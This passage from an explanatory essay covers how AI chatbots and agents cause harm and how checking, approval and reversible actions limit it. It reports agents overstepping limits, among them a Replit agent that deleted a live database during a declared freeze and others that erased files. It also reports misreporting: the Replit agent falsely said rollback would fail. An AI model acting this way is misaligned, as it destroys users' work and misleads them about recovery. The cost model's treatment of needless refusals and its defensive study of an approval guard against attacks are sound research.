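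His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A correction at any time in those three months could have spared him some of the poisoning, but ChatGPT had no way to detect that he was eating bromide. A question about what the replacement was for would have added one sentence before the answer.

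A later lawsuit alleges that similarly gradual advice led to a worse outcome. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege the chatbot designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine. If they are right, a warning could still have helped until she died.

### Actions by software agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from Replit, whose software writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

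The agent then confessed, calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and saying that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got his data back. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

So the deletion was reversible, and the agent's most dangerous act afterwards was to claim otherwise. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent took full responsibility, named the harm and made no excuses, so its apology would have scored well on social adequacy. But Lemkin needed an accurate report of what had happened and what he could still do. He later told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's account.

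Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, offered a refund and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback systems and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. That mode gives the user a chance to think before the agent acts.

Undo also has limits that users need to know in advance. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but leaves the live database unchanged. Replit says the live database has its own recovery method, with seven days of history on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans. A Core user who notices a deletion on day eight may be unable to reverse it.

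Other agents have acted faster than anyone could object. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a Cursor agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 460 a second, based on the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, a person who saw the first deletion would have lost hundreds of files before pressing a key.

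Some losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. The engineer Jack Vanlightly writes about both Lemkin's database and a user whose files Google's Gemini agent deleted a few days later. He attributes Lemkin's recovery partly to luck, since Lemkin ignored the agent's advice.

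After such a mistake, an agent can still help by stopping at once, because further changes may make recovery harder. It can then list what it deleted and when, and separate what it knows about the backups from what it is guessing.

### When checking first is worthwhile

A simple calculation can help decide whether to check a reply before delivering it or correct it afterward if necessary. Let $p$ be the chance that the reply is bad, and $q$ the share of bad replies that a prior check would catch. A bad reply does harm $E$ as soon as the recipient sees it. It does further harm $g$ per minute until a correction arrives after $t$ minutes, and it leaves harm $L$ that outlasts the correction. Checking first imposes a burden $w$ per reply.

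Without a check, the expected harm is $p(E + gt + L)$. A check reduces this to the share it misses, but adds its own cost, for a total of

$$w + p(1-q)(E + gt + L).$$

This total is the smaller of the two, so checking first is worthwhile, when

$$pq(E + gt + L) > w.$$

The table applies the rule to two errors. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Wrong date | Leaked home address |
|---|---|---|
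| Chance that the reply is bad ($p$) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of bad replies caught ($q$) | 50% | 80% |
| Harm on exposure ($E$) | $0 | $500 |
| Harm per minute ($g$) | $0.01 | $1 |
| Minutes until correction ($t$) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm that outlasts the correction ($L$) | $0.05 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm prevented by checking | $0.0015 | $4.41 |
| Cost of checking ($w$) | $0.01 | $0.01 |

Checking for a wrong date costs a cent and prevents less than a sixth of a cent of harm, so the chatbot should answer and correct itself later. A leaked address is only a twentieth as likely as a wrong date, but checking for one prevents harm worth more than 400 times the cost of the check.

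By this rule, even an instant correction removes only $gt$, which is two-thirds of the harm from the wrong date ($0.10 out of $0.15) but less than 0.2% of the harm from the leaked address ($10 out of $5,510). Better or faster apologies from a chatbot would therefore do almost nothing for the person whose address it leaked.

These results depend on who receives the reply and what they do with it. The same wrong date could lead someone to buy a nonrefundable $200 ticket. With $L = 200$, checking would prevent about $2 of expected harm and easily be worthwhile. Moffatt's loss rose with each booking, so $L$ can depend on $t$, and a correction that arrives before the recipient acts can reduce $L$. For the address, the figures are averages over very different recipients. Most people would do nothing with a stranger's address, but a violent former partner might use it to do harm that no sum of money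 properly represents.

### Reasons not to check everything

If a check could only help, companies might as well run one on every reply. But its cost includes more than a moment's delay, because it will sometimes block a reply that was fine. Let $c$ be the cost of the delay and the computing, $f$ the share of sound replies that the check blocks, and $h$ the harm of each needless refusal. Then

$$w = c + (1-p)fh.$$

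Suppose that $c$ is one cent, $h$ is one dollar and $f$ is 7%, roughly the rate at which the sentence checker SentGuard flagged safe text. Checking now costs about eight cents per reply, still far less than the $4.41 of harm it prevents when one reply in a thousand leaks an address. But if a chatbot checked every conversation, including those about recipes and homework, perhaps only one reply in 100,000 would contain a leak. Checking would then prevent about 4.4 cents of harm per reply and cost eight. It would make more sense to check only replies that contain something resembling an address.

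Waiting can also do lasting harm. Someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding needs the first instruction immediately. A person who has just admitted to thinking about suicide may take a curt refusal or a long silence as rejection. In both cases $h$ or $c$ is large, and the best preparation is to work out a good first sentence before anyone asks, as training on revised answers can do.

A check also helps little if it can't detect the fault. The number that Meta's assistant gave Smethurst looked like any other phone number, so rereading the reply would not have revealed that it was private. Comparing the number with the rail company's contact page might have. Without that comparison, $q$ is close to zero.

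A person can instead approve each step before an agent takes it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) notes that most commercial agents rarely ask for approval, so users often miss the chance to intervene in time. When people did supervise an agent, they tended to confirm a step, diagnose any problem, correct it and have the agent redo the work. The researchers' model of this pattern places periodic confirmation points to minimise the expected time to complete the task correctly.

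A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that a step takes $s$ seconds and goes wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and that each confirmation takes the user $m$ seconds. Asking every $k$ steps costs $m/k$ seconds per step. An error wastes about $k/2$ steps, on average, before the next confirmation reveals it, which adds about $\varepsilon sk/2$ seconds per step. The total is lowest at

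$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2m}{\varepsilon s}}.$$

With ten-second steps, a 1% error rate and 20-second confirmations, the agent should ask for confirmation roughly every 20 steps. But this calculation counts only wasted time and assumes the agent can redo the work. If the seventh step deletes a database that has no backup, a confirmation at step 20 is too late. The agent should ask before that step, however recently it last asked.

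### Making actions reversible

The other way to reduce harm is to lower $L$, by arranging things so that people can undo a mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the outside world. A program can always roll back the context by cutting text off the end, but it can only partly roll back the world. The paper calls an action $a$ reversible if some other action $a^{-1}$ undoes it exactly:

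$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}.$$

Here $\mathrm{id}$ means everything is as it was before. Moving a file to another folder is usually reversible, since the agent can move it back. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or compensating would take too many resources.

By this standard, showing somebody a sentence is an irreversible action. A program can delete the stranger's phone number from the chatbot's context, but not from Smethurst's memory. Sending an email is irreversible for the same reason, unless the program first holds it in an outbox for a minute. The delay leaves time to cancel the email before anyone receives it, just as a buffer leaves time to withdraw streamed text before anyone sees it.

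Many actions can't be exactly undone but can be remedied. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that borrow error-recovery methods from databases. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a job, then runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. An agent that had booked a flight, a hotel and a taxi would cancel the taxi first and the flight last. STRATUS divides work into short transactions, saves the state before each one, and has a separate undo agent reverse any that worsen a measure of severity. Compensation can still leave a loss, such as a cancellation fee.

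Restoring the environment is not enough if the agent still has the reasoning that led to the failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a record of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state when its approach no longer seems worth continuing. The agent has to give a concrete reason, and it keeps a lesson from the failure. A chatbot with a similar mechanism could have dropped the soulmate persona after the first failed meeting and kept a record that it had misled Micky Small.

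An agent can also use reversibility to decide when to ask for approval, so that users don't have to confirm every step. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents use into five levels according to whether a user could undo a mistake. A tool's level can also depend on how the agent uses it. They then tested a guard that uses these levels on 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of those runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify an action that an attack had led to. The guard stopped the agent for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

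With so few interruptions, this is much more attractive than asking about everything, although 29 attacks are a small sample. It is also hard to decide what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings differed from the tools' own descriptions for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those matched the draft ratings.

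In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. A copy made after a deletion can't restore what was deleted, so an agent that relies on undoing its mistakes has to prepare for them before it acts.
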